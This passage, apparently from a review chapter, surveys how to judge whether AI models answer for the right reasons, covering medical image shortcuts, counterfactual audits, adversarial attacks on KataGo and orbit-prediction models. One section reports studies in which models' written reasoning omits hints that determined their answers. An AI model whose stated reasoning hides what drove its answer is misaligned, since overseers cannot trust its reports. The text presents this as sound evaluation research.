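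Multiple-choice questions make such cases more likely, because a model can often reach the answer without the evidence, and even simpler questions make the problem worse. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (2025) asked models whether medical images showed typical or atypical anatomy. The models correctly labelled most of the atypical images, but most models also labelled the majority of the typical images atypical. When they correctly labelled an image atypical, most models generally did not give the actual abnormality as their reason.

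Graders can also be generous when they judge reasoning as a whole. In the pilot study *Intelligence without intuition*, the median ratings for three models' reasoning about low-back pain were all "competent" or "proficient". A grader who gives an overall rating can miss a specific false claim that they would catch when checking each part.

As accuracy rises, the reasons for right answers matter more, but some recent studies examine only the errors. Diyasena, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes*, found that GPT-5.2 answered 95% to 97% of questions correctly on a British exam for physicians. They looked for where each wrong answer's explanation departed from the official one, but did not grade the explanations for right answers. *Diagnostic performance of large language models on the NEJM image challenge* also classified only errors. On the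 picture quiz that Jin and colleagues used, it attributed 10 of 12 errors by OpenAI's o4-mini-high to faulty diagnostic logic. Misread images may therefore have become less of a problem on that quiz, though a right answer could still come with a poor description of the image.

### Reasons that did not produce the answer

An explanation can satisfy every grader without reflecting how the model reached its answer. *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025) tested models on Italian medical questions after replacing the images with blank ones. On a question that needed an electrocardiogram showing a particular kind of heart attack, several models described its abnormalities in confident detail, although the image was blank. With other substitutions, a model kept its answer but supported it with a contradictory description of the image. The descriptions used a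 cardiologist's vocabulary, but they can't have been the source of the answers.

Miki and colleagues' results raise the same doubt about ordinary exam questions. Claude Opus 4.5 got 75 of the 94 questions right with the images, 76 without them and 71 with images from a different question. GPT-5.1's results were similar (75, 73 and 69). These models rarely needed the images, so even an accurate description of a finding may have had little to do with the answer. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 83 to 72 without the images, so it did rely on them.

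*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) compares how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 with how it said it did. Some internal features gave the approximate size of the sum, others gave its last digit, and the combination produced 95. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the one and adding the tens. A maths teacher would accept that explanation, and it would score well against any criteria for explaining addition. The model had probably learned the explanation from people's descriptions of arithmetic, separately from learning to add. Nisbett and Wilson suspected something similar of professionals who give the textbook reason for a judgement.

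The model explained its addition after giving the answer. Many newer models write out their reasoning first, and the written steps can then affect what follows. Researchers test whether this reasoning leaves out an important influence by planting one. *CRoS* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. Choose questions that the model answers correctly.
2. Add a hint that suggests a wrong answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
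4. Count how often the written reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models' written reasoning mentioned a hint that they had used to reach an answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in about 39%, so the reasoning usually left out something that had determined the answer. Both models are old now, but newer work has found the same omission. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) collected cases in which a user's tentative suggestion changed a wrong answer to a right one. It excluded cases in which the reasoning mentioned following the suggestion, and there were only three.

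A planted hint is an artificial influence, and a model that omits it from its written reasoning may still report other influences accurately. The tests show that written reasoning can be seriously incomplete, but not how often this happens on ordinary medical cases.

Scoring by experts' criteria can't detect such an omission and would penalise a model for disclosing the hint. Suppose an explanation makes two claims that fully match the criteria for sepsis, and scores 1. If the model truthfully adds that it chose sepsis because the user had suggested it, this third claim matches no criterion and the score falls to 0.67. Training a model to raise its expert alignment would therefore reward it for leaving that claim out.

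Checking whether a model's answer follows from its reasons catches a different fault. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a model that called a breast X-ray normal but correctly gave it category 0, which means that the patient needs more imaging. Another model also called the X-ray normal and gave it category 1, the label for a normal result. That label matched its reading but was wrong. The first model scores higher on accuracy, even though it contradicted itself. The models' answers and reasons agreed most of the time, but on this scale both were usually wrong. Consistency is therefore a weak test, as it was for the puzzle rules.

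The fault also occurs in reverse. In one of Ajmal and colleagues' cases, a model's reasoning contained signs of a blockage at the exit of the stomach, the correct diagnosis, but its final answer was a blockage further down, in the duodenum. Automated graders gave it full marks for diagnosis, apparently because the reasoning was fluent, while the physicians gave it zero.

### When the expert is wrong

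All these comparisons treat the expert's answer or criteria as the standard, but a strong model can expose errors in either. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems, with solutions, from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The researchers graded models only on their final answers, which were numbers that are hard to guess.

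GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to have made mistakes on several problems. When the researchers went back to the specialists, the specialists found subtle errors in their own solutions, and each corrected solution agreed with the model's answer. The model's final score was 49 out of 50, and no other model solved the remaining problem.

Specialists rechecked their solutions when they disagreed with Astra, but an error they shared with it would have gone unnoticed. Two independent calculations are unlikely to produce the same wrong number, but some specialists had used AI tools to solve their problems, so the calculations may not all have been independent.

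Experts' reasons are harder to check than a physics calculation, which can be repeated to settle a disagreement. A fixed list of criteria also gives a model no credit for a valid reason that the experts did not include. This could matter for the cosmology maps in T-FIX, where the task is to estimate two properties of the universe from a map of its matter. Havaldar and colleagues note that researchers do not yet know how to read those properties from such maps, though neural networks trained for the purpose can estimate them. If a language model described a real pattern that one of these networks uses but cosmologists have not identified, T-FIX would score the claim as zero.

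## Errors that show reliance on irrelevant cues

A model's errors may reveal that it relied on an irrelevant cue, even when its explanation leaves that cue out, because such a model tends to fail where the cue is missing or misleading. Chest drains are the standard example. Doctors treat a pneumothorax by inserting a drain, so many X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" also show one. A network can score well by detecting the drain, which is often easier to see than the pneumothorax itself. It will then do worst on the patients it is meant to find, those who are still undiagnosed.

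### Why accuracy on similar data is not enough

Training rewards a network for matching the labels, whatever evidence it uses. Developers usually test it on X-rays held back from the same collection, where a chest drain predicts the label just as well. Suppose a drain appears in 75% of X-rays with a pneumothorax and 25% of those without, roughly the proportions that *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) built into its training data. A network that detected only drains would be right on 75% of the test X-rays, but it would miss every pneumothorax in an emergency department where no patient has a drain yet. A larger test set from the same collection would give a more precise estimate of the 75% accuracy without revealing this failure.

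The problem also occurs outside medicine. *Beyond Measurement Metrics* (Cherepanov, Sessler and colleagues, 2026) examined a popular dataset for training neural networks to recognise which application, such as Skype or Netflix, sent a piece of encrypted internet traffic. On average, 87% of an application's connection identifiers (its combinations of port numbers and protocol) appeared in no other application. Many studies also split such data at random, so pieces of the same connection end up in both the training set and the test set. A neural network could therefore score highly by recognising identifiers, without learning anything useful about the content of the traffic.

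According to *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), better evidence that a network uses a misleading cue comes from changing the cue, breaking its link with the label, or comparing images of the same tissue taken under different conditions. The presence of the cue in the data does not prove that the network uses it, and neither does a successful probe for the cue.

### Testing at another hospital

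The simplest check for reliance on irrelevant cues is to test the network on images from a hospital that supplied none of its training data. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, did this with 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai and Indiana University. They measured performance by AUC, which here is the chance that the network scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random X-ray without it. Guessing gives 0.5.

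Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai. Its AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from those two hospital systems and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Pneumonia was far more common at Mount Sinai (34.2% of X-rays) than at NIH (1.2%), so ranking the X-rays by hospital system alone gave an AUC of 0.861. When the network was tested on each system separately, where knowing the hospital could not help, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

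They then varied how strongly a patient's hospital predicted pneumonia. Every training set had the same overall rate of pneumonia and included 10,000 patients from each of the two hospital systems.

| Pneumonia rate in training | AUC, same two systems | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 0.1% at Mount Sinai, 9.9% at NIH | 0.849 | 0.683 |

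The networks appeared to improve as the hospital became a better predictor of pneumonia, but the improvement did not carry over to Indiana. Performance there appeared to decline, though this is less certain because only 39 of the Indiana films showed pneumonia. The original network, trained on both hospital systems, also did somewhat better at Indiana than networks trained on either system alone, so pooling the data may have improved the network while also inflating its test score.

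In this study, the heat maps that highlighted the metal "L" and "R" markers technicians place beside the patient came from a network that Zech and colleagues had trained to identify the hospital, not from their pneumonia network. The hospital network was right for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai films. The markers were particularly influential, but most regions of a typical NIH film were enough on their own to identify the hospital. The study shows that networks exploit differences between hospitals when detecting pneumonia, but it does not establish which marks the pneumonia network used. It is still often cited, including in *MedicalPatchNet*, as proof that the pneumonia network relied on the metal markers.

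A network trained at a single hospital can still rely on irrelevant cues. At Mount Sinai, a network correctly identified whether every portable X-ray came from the emergency department or an inpatient ward, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with the colours inverted. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

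*Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) describes a more extreme case, from a 2021 study by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee. Many early networks for detecting COVID-19 were trained on positive films from one collection and negative films from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the disease. The team rebuilt such a training set from positive films gathered online, many of them from scientific publications, and negative films from NIH. Their network had an AUC of 0.992 on new films from the same sources but 0.76 on films from other hospitals, losing about half of its advantage over guessing. All ten network designs they tested showed a similar drop.

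To test whether unusually clear cases in the films from publications, rather than irrelevant cues, explained the gap, the team counted an outside film as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 on it, and the gap remained.

A good result at another hospital does not rule out shortcuts, because some shortcuts work in many places. In both COVID-19 datasets, a larger share of men than women had the disease. The same kind of network, retrained to predict sex, did so very accurately even on films from the other dataset. The COVID-19 network could therefore have used sex as a cue, which would also have helped it at the new hospitals. The retraining shows only that the cue was available, but even the 0.76 may overstate how well the network recognised the disease. Chest drains raise the same problem, since hospitals everywhere use them.

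### Looking for what the errors share

When accuracy drops at a new hospital, researchers still have to find the cause. They can group the errors and check what the X-rays have in common. A doctor's list of signs similarly helped explain why an eye-disease network kept grading mild cases too high. DeGrave reports that earlier researchers discovered that networks relied on chest drains by comparing results between groups of patients.

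A network might find 90% of pneumothoraces on chest X-rays that show a drain and 50% on those that don't. If three quarters of the affected patients have a drain, the network finds 80% overall, and the gap can't be seen from that figure alone. The gap is strong reason to suspect that the network relies on the drain, but it does not prove it, because doctors may leave small pneumothoraces undrained, and those are also harder to see.

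This comparison is possible only if someone already suspects drains and has labelled them. Other methods sort heat maps or activations into clusters automatically, so that a person can look for a suspicious one. *Validating Automatic Concept-Based Explanations for AI-Based Digital Histopathology* (Sauter, Lodde and colleagues, 2022) tested one such method on microscope images of skin tumours. The method cuts the images into pieces, clusters the pieces that produce similar activations, and uses TCAV to score how each cluster affects the output. The researchers added several kinds of bias to the training data, and the method made four of them visible. But they knew which biases they had added, and they found some tissue clusters less intuitive than clusters from everyday photographs, so someone looking for an unknown bias could easily miss it.

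### Changing the suspected cue

Researchers can test a suspected cue by changing it and leaving the rest of the image alone. In the COVID-19 study, heat maps had highlighted the "L" and "R" markers, the edges of the films and the patients' shoulders. The team swapped the markers between a positive film and a negative one. On the negative film, the swap raised the network's estimated odds of COVID-19 from about one in a million to roughly even. On the positive film, the odds fell from about 22,000:1 to about 79:1, so the network still classified it as positive. Swapping random patches of the same size rarely had as much effect. Moving the shoulders to the top corners of a negative film multiplied the odds of COVID-19 by more than 600. Tests on a random sample of films confirmed both effects.

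Surgeons mark skin with a violet ink that sometimes appears in photographs of suspicious moles. According to DeGrave, one team applied the ink to patients' skin and found that an approved skin-cancer system gave different output for the same moles before and after.

### Images that flip the decision

Researchers can easily swap a marker, but they cannot remove an unusual pigment pattern from a mole without changing anything else. A generative network can instead alter an image until a classifier labels it differently. Experts can then describe what changed in this counterfactual image without having to guess the cue beforehand. The COVID-19 team used a version of this method. Their generative network made positive films look negative and vice versa, and it often altered the markers and the brightness of the image borders as well as the lungs. However, it had learned the differences between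 the two collections of films rather than the behaviour of a particular classifier.

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues applied the idea to five skin-lesion classifiers, first in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* and then in the published version, *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023). The task was to tell melanomas from harmless lesions that resemble them. The classifiers were:

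- DeepDerm, a reproduction of a well-known academic classifier
- ModelDerm 2018, an academic classifier with a later version approved for use in Europe
- Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD), two smartphone apps
- SIIM-ISIC, a smaller copy of the winner of a 2020 competition.

The audit used ordinary photographs and dermoscopic images, which doctors take with a magnifying instrument. It had four steps:

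1. For each classifier and each type of image, train a generative network to make altered versions of a lesion. The versions must look realistic, stay close to the original and bring the classifier's output to a chosen value.
2. For each lesion, make one version that the classifier calls benign and one that it calls malignant. Discard pairs that fail to flip the decision or that contain visible artefacts.
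3. Show the pairs to two dermatologists in random order, without revealing which classifier was involved or which version it called malignant. Ask which version looks more like melanoma and what differs between them.
4. Count how often each difference appears, and in which direction.

An earlier version of the generative method could also change features that had no effect on the classifier. For example, if harmless lesions in the training images usually had more hair, it might add hair to every "benign" version. DeGrave and colleagues changed the training so that generated images only had to resemble real images in general, not those the classifier calls benign. The final analysis covered 100 dermoscopic images and 92 ordinary photographs for each classifier. The dermatologists described the differences in the first 100 pairs in their own words. For later pairs, they chose from a list of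 these descriptions and could add new ones.

| Cue | Dermatologists' use of it | Effect on the classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Sign of melanoma | Towards melanoma for all, except ModelDerm on dermoscopic images |
| More colours in the lesion | Sign of melanoma | Usually towards melanoma |
| Atypical pigment network | Sign of melanoma | Towards melanoma for DeepDerm, Scanoma and SSCD |
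| Blue-white veil | Sign of melanoma | Towards melanoma, mainly for SIIM-ISIC |
| Brown spots on nearby skin | Possible sign of sun damage | Direction depends on the classifier |
| Hair on nearby skin | No established use | Usually towards benign in dermoscopic images, sometimes towards melanoma in photographs |
| Pinker skin throughout the image | No established use | Towards benign for DeepDerm, towards melanoma for Scanoma |
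| Darker nearby skin | No established use | Towards melanoma in photographs, most often for SIIM-ISIC |

The classifiers relied on much of what dermatologists look for. A darker lesion was the most common difference for every classifier and both types of image. The classifiers agreed less about the surrounding skin, where the same cue could shift two classifiers' predictions in opposite directions. If hair or pinkness were a reliable sign of disease, the classifiers would probably agree more, although some of the disagreement may come from their having been trained on different images.

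The dermatologists and the classifiers generally agreed on which version looked more like melanoma. ModelDerm was the exception, and on dermoscopic images it disagreed with the dermatologists more often than chance would predict. It had never trained on such images, so that result is weak evidence of how it handles ordinary photographs. Scanoma agreed with the dermatologists most closely, but other classifiers were more accurate. As with the photographs of everyday objects, agreement with people predicted accuracy poorly.

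To check the method, DeGrave and colleagues directly shifted the colour of 20,260 dermoscopic images. DeepDerm rated pinker images as more benign and Scanoma rated them as more malignant, which matched the results from the counterfactual images. This is good evidence for the pinkness result, but the researchers could not change most of the other cues as cleanly.

The counterfactual images also helped explain individual errors. Scanoma called one harmless lesion malignant because it was dark and had an atypical pigment network, and the dermatologists on the team would have ordered a biopsy for the same reasons. Another false alarm depended on both the darkness of the lesion and the smooth look of the skin around it. Only the second error suggests that Scanoma relied on an irrelevant cue, though both lower an accuracy score equally.

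A cue that appears in many of the audit's image pairs need not have a large effect, since it may just be easy to see or easy for the generative network to change. The dermatologists could report only differences they could notice and name. They also could not separate skin tone from lighting in the images. SIIM-ISIC might treat dark skin itself as a sign of melanoma, or it might respond to lighting and camera settings that often suit dark skin badly. Either is worrying because the model was trained only on light skin.

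### Cues that may be real signs of disease

A cue that experts don't use is not necessarily a shortcut. Guidelines for diagnosing melanoma don't include brown spots, for example, but these can indicate sun exposure, which raises the risk of melanoma. Hair may show where on the body a lesion is. DeGrave and colleagues leave open whether such cues are medically relevant, but Stanford's institute for human-centred AI quotes Roxana Daneshjou, one of the audit's senior authors, as calling the link between hairiness and melanoma an incorrect association. The audit can't show whether it is incorrect, because it tested whether the classifiers respond to hair, not whether hair helps to predict melanoma.

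The most direct way to test whether a classifier relies on an irrelevant cue is to photograph the same lesion under different conditions. Changing the lighting or camera does not change the disease, so if the classifier's answer changes, it is responding to something irrelevant. A simulated version of this test suggests that pinkness is such a cue, because shifting the colours changed the output while the lesion stayed the same.

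Whether a cue is useful also depends on when it appears. A chest drain or surgical ink is there because a doctor has already found or suspected something, so it can't help with the first diagnosis. Brown spots might help, since they are there before anyone examines the patient. To test this, researchers could photograph lesions in a standard way before biopsy, at clinics that supplied no training data, and check whether the spots predict melanoma among lesions that otherwise look alike. They would also need to account for age, because if the spots predict melanoma only by showing that a patient is old, they add nothing for a doctor who knows the patient's age. Zech and colleagues make a similar point about portable scanners. Very sick patients are more likely to have a portable X-ray, so the type of scanner may predict pneumonia at every hospital and still be of little use to a doctor.

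Researchers also use counterfactual images to look for signs that doctors have missed. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024) describe a Google system in which experts from several fields interpret the cues that generated images highlight. The 2023 paper of the same title treats the results as hypotheses, which is appropriate when a cue has only been shown to affect a classifier.

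### Shortcuts in large pretrained models

Many newer medical systems start from a large model pretrained on a broad collection of images, sometimes with matching text. Tests from 2025 and 2026 still find shortcuts in these systems, though the greater variety of images might be expected to make shortcuts less useful. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* describes a test of 20 pretrained models on 99,392 pieces of tissue images from 34 medical centres. Several models grouped images more by the centre they came from than by the biology they showed. This grouping alone would not prove reliance, but the test also varied how closely the centre matched the diagnosis, and linked the models' access to technical cues with later errors.

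Chest drains also remain a problem. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) reports that earlier researchers found a similar pattern in several models based on CLIP, a method that trains a model to match images with text. It also cites a comparison across four X-ray collections that found no network design consistently robust and attributed this more to the data than to the designs. This fits the COVID-19 study, where all ten designs failed in much the same way.

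It is less clear why a particular model takes a shortcut. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) notes that researchers have documented the behaviour well, but it found no earlier work that traced a shortcut to specific components of a medical vision transformer.

### How well the remedies work

Removing a cue may not solve the problem, because networks often have other irrelevant cues they can use. The COVID-19 team cropped the films to remove the markers and retrained the network, but its results at other hospitals did not improve. DeGrave suggests that the network switched to other differences between the collections, such as the patient's position or the texture of the image.

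The team got better results by training another network on positive and negative films from the same hospitals and the same period. Its AUC on outside films was 0.80, compared with 0.70 for a network trained on about twenty times as many films from two separate collections in one region. It scored about the same on new films from its own hospitals, so the internal test was no longer misleading. However, some heat maps still highlighted irrelevant areas, and 0.80 is far below the near-perfect scores that had made the early systems look ready for use.

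Other remedies change how the network is trained. *MIMM-X* (Fay, Reguigui and colleagues, 2025) reports that separating the features of a disease from several shortcuts at once, by reducing the mutual information between them, reduced shortcut learning on three collections of X-rays and MRI scans. Training on experts' explanations may also help. The melanoma network that Chanda and colleagues trained to match dermatologists' outlines had heat-map values 35.9 times as high inside the lesion as outside, compared with 4.1 times for an ordinary network. Because its training rewarded such maps, this is only weak evidence that it had stopped using the surrounding skin.

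Many remedies need labels showing which images contain the shortcut, and these are often missing. To test CLIP-based models, *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) had chest drain labels only for X-rays with a pneumothorax, so it used a separate network to label the rest. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* also used a drain detector, which had an AUC of 0.84 on just 60 test images, and kept only the detector's most confident labels. Errors in such labels can make a remedy look better or worse than it is.

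*Shaping &amp; Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) proposes a method that doesn't need drain labels. A sparse autoencoder extracts 12,288 features from a pretrained X-ray model, and the researchers keep the 120 that best separate films with and without a pneumothorax. A language model flags the features that appear to represent something other than evidence of the disease, and training reduces the network's reliance on those features. In one version, the language model's instructions don't mention drains or tubes, so the method could in principle find a shortcut nobody had suspected.

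The language model would also have to make the hardest judgement, which is whether a cue is medically relevant. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* warns that forcing a network to ignore a cue can remove a real medical difference along with a shortcut. If brown spots do help to predict melanoma, a language model that relies only on the current guidelines might flag them as irrelevant, and forcing the classifier to ignore them would make it worse.

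## Errors that show a concept is missing

A network can also fail without any misleading cue. It may handle ordinary cases better than an expert but get nearly every case in some unusual family wrong, even though the same idea would solve both. This can happen because training rewards right answers only on the cases that come up. If a family makes up one case in 10,000, failing all of it lowers accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. An expert who has the general concept can apply it to a case they have never seen, so repeated failure on one family suggests that the network learned something narrower than that concept. The best-studied example comes from the board game Go.

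### Groups, liberties and capture

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a grid, usually 19 by 19 lines. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A single stone in the open has four liberties, and a pair of touching stones has six. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes it from the board.

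A group is alive if its owner can always prevent its capture, and dead if its owner can no longer save it. Players rarely play these fights out to the end, so a large part of the skill is judging which groups are alive.

### How a weak player beats KataGo

KataGo, a program far stronger than any human player, combines a neural network with search and learned by playing against itself, much as AlphaZero did. Its search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second network, the adversary, purely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. Their first adversary tricked KataGo into passing, which ended the game while it was behind. The researchers blocked that trick with a hand-written rule and trained again. The new adversary found a different method:

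1. It places a small group that looks dead.
2. KataGo surrounds the group, and its surrounding stones join up into a ring.
3. The adversary slowly surrounds the ring from outside.
4. It fills the ring's last liberties and captures every stone in it.

Until late in a typical game, KataGo could have saved the ring of stones with moves that a player with only a few months' experience might find. But it usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often did not reflect the danger until one move before the capture.

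| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helps, but ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end home hardware. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits on each of five winnable positions from games it had lost, and it chose a losing move every time.

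The adversary plays badly. It ranked as a novice on a public Go server, and a beginner on the research team beat it. It wins only by exploiting a particular weakness. A Go expert on the team studied its games and then, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a top KataGo-based program. The expert won even after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the method against several other programs. A person could hardly have learned the method if it depended on an exact sequence of moves, so KataGo's errors must share a property that people can recognise.

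### Why KataGo misjudges rings

David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested to Wang and colleagues that Go programs like it struggle to judge whether a ring-shaped group is alive. Rings are normally very rare. Most groups branch like a tree, and a method that works on them may fail on a group that loops back to itself. For instance, a network could total a group's liberties by passing counts from stone to stone, which would work on a branching group but might count the same liberties more than once in a ring. This is only an illustration, as the researchers did not establish what method KataGo uses.

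They did test whether the ring itself caused the misjudgement, using pairs of positions that differed by only one or two stones, so that the ring was closed in one and broken in the other. The change didn't affect the best moves, which groups were alive or who was winning. Yet many versions of KataGo's network, used without search, evaluated the two positions very differently. Breaking the ring also sharply changed a few sets of activations in layer 26, but a similar small change had no such effect when the ring was already broken. There were only a few pairs, but they are better evidence about the cause than the win rates are, because almost everything except the ring stayed the same.

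KataGo's trouble with rings may be part of a wider weakness. Earlier in its training, the adversary won by capturing large groups that had few liberties and often weren't rings, although this worked only when KataGo used little or no search. Go programs have also had trouble with ladders, in which one player chases a group diagonally across the board through a long series of forced moves. A ladder is often the first tactic a beginner learns. KataGo handles ladders because its developers wrote a separate module to work them out, but developers can do this only for weaknesses they already know about.

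### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting about 0.08% of its practice games from ring positions. Wu spent hours adding contrasting examples, such as the same group with different numbers of liberties. Within about five months the original adversary had almost stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the updated networks, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings but in a slightly different way.

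In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this repair after more training, along with two others. In one, KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the original design made rings hard to recognise.

| Repair | Result against newly trained adversaries |
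|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions, up to May 2024 | Lost 56% of games at 65,536 visits |
| Nine rounds of alternating training | Lost 42% at 65,536 visits to the final adversary, and 81% at 512 visits to a separately trained one |
| Vision transformer | Also lost to ring attacks |

After nine rounds, KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries in most games. But the separately trained adversary needed less than 5% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The successful attacks differed in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it. People find these differences subtle and the versions about equally easy to defend against. Someone who understood why the first ring was in danger would have been able to defend the others, whereas KataGo seems to have learned about particular kinds of ring.

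The vision transformer played at a professional level but still lost, so the convolutional design is unlikely to have caused the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because an opponent with the same weakness never exploits it. The repairs made KataGo harder to beat, and Wang and colleagues think it plausible that much more training of this kind would make attacks impractical to find because of the computation required. Networks released since May 2024 may also defend better.

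### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

KataGo's weakness appeared in the game it was trained to play. A network may also do its own task almost perfectly and reveal a gap only when researchers give it a related one. The astronomer Johannes Kepler could predict planets' positions very accurately because he had found that their orbits are ellipses, but he could not explain why. Isaac Newton later derived those orbits from a law of gravity that applies to much else:

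F = G · m₁m₂ / r²

Here F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would come to rely on Newton's law. They trained a transformer on ten million sequences of planets' positions, each from a different simulated solar system. Its predictions for new systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. The researchers then tested it on forces:

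1. They continued the network's training on a small number of examples in which the correct output was the gravitational force. This further training is called fine-tuning.
2. They had the network predict the force in other cases.
3. They used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, to express the predicted forces in terms of the two masses and the distance.

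The test gives a network a few examples that many rules could fit, to see what the network tends to assume when it extends them. A physicist given the same examples would soon try Newton's law.

The network predicted the forces on the planets of our solar system poorly after seeing 1% of the true values. In a larger test with about 10,000 simulated systems, symbolic regression gave a different formula for each of five samples of the network's predictions, and none was Newton's law. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which leaves out distance. As a control, the researchers trained a very simple predictor on the same examples but gave it the true masses, positions and velocities. Symbolic regression then found Newton's law in all five samples, so the task was possible.

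Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it builds a different law for each sample. The five formulas are weak evidence for that, because they all describe one fine-tuned network. When predictions fit no simple formula, a small change in the sample can make the search return a different formula. The failure to recover Newton's law is better supported.

In their experiments with the board game Othello, networks trained on records of games chose a legal move more than 99% of the time. When the researchers fine-tuned the networks to reconstruct the board, they often got it wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The networks had apparently learned only enough about the board to list the legal moves, which is less than a player knows.

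### Objections to the orbit test

Fine-tuning changes the network, so it may destroy the knowledge it is meant to reveal. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment and compared fine-tuning with a linear probe, which leaves the network unchanged. The table shows how closely each method's force predictions matched the true forces in 50 new test sets.

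| Method | Correlation with the true force |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer only | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 |

The force was much easier to read from the network than from the positions alone. Fine-tuning the whole network removed that advantage and left the predictions far worse than those from the raw positions. Internò and colleagues attribute the damage partly to narrow fine-tuning data, in which the star always had the same mass. The network lost information about speed and distance. This objection seriously weakens the claim that the network had learned nothing about forces, but it applies less well to the larger test by Vafa and colleagues, in which the stars' masses varied. A probe also can't show that the network uses the force to predict orbits.

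In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute the error to how the network received the positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own symbol, so the network had to learn which intervals were neighbours, and it learned this only roughly. Without accurate positions, a network can't work out a planet's distance from the sun or the force on it.

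Liu and colleagues trained new networks on the coordinates themselves, with some noise added to make predictions more stable. What the networks learned depended on how many earlier positions they were given. With 100 positions, probes recovered the measurements of the ellipse almost perfectly (an R² of about 0.998) and the forces less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, probes recovered the forces (about 0.999) better than the measurements of the ellipse. Two positions are enough for Newton's method, which calculates the next step from the current motion, while fitting an ellipse takes a longer stretch of the orbit.

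The network that saw more positions also made better predictions. So a network may fail a test of Newton's law because it has learned another real and useful concept, Kepler's ellipses. Ellipses are narrower than Newton's law because they describe a planet's path around a star but not the force involved. Liu and colleagues used a simpler version of the task and relied on probes, so they have not shown that the original network used ellipses.

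### Simple questions that frontier models still get wrong

The strongest current models can solve research problems in mathematics and still fail at tasks that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects 544 such questions, grouped into families of four similar ones. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

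The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and closely related questions, their average fell to 85.8%. Much of that drop could come from random slips, since a model that missed 3% of questions at random would get all four questions in a family right only about 89% of the time. The five models also succeeded at least once on every family when they had several tries, whereas KataGo's failures on rings were much more systematic.

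The kinds of question that models got wrong are more informative than the drop in the score. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra time to reason helped much less with these questions than with text questions. A model that miscounts mugs in a picture may count correctly when it reads a list of them, so its error may come more from how it reads images than from an inability to count. The 73% also depends on how many questions involved pictures, and Kelly and colleagues deliberately chose questions on which a failure would be surprising.

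Other recent tests support the finding. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which has 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people, also found consistent weaknesses in models. In *StateSight* (2026), which tests spatial reasoning from pictures, the most common error was misreading the image, followed by a wrong approach to the problem.

### What a repeated error can show

A wrong answer may be a random slip, or it may mean that the network lacks a concept, has it but doesn't apply it, or has a narrower version of it than an expert does. Further tests can help tell these causes apart.

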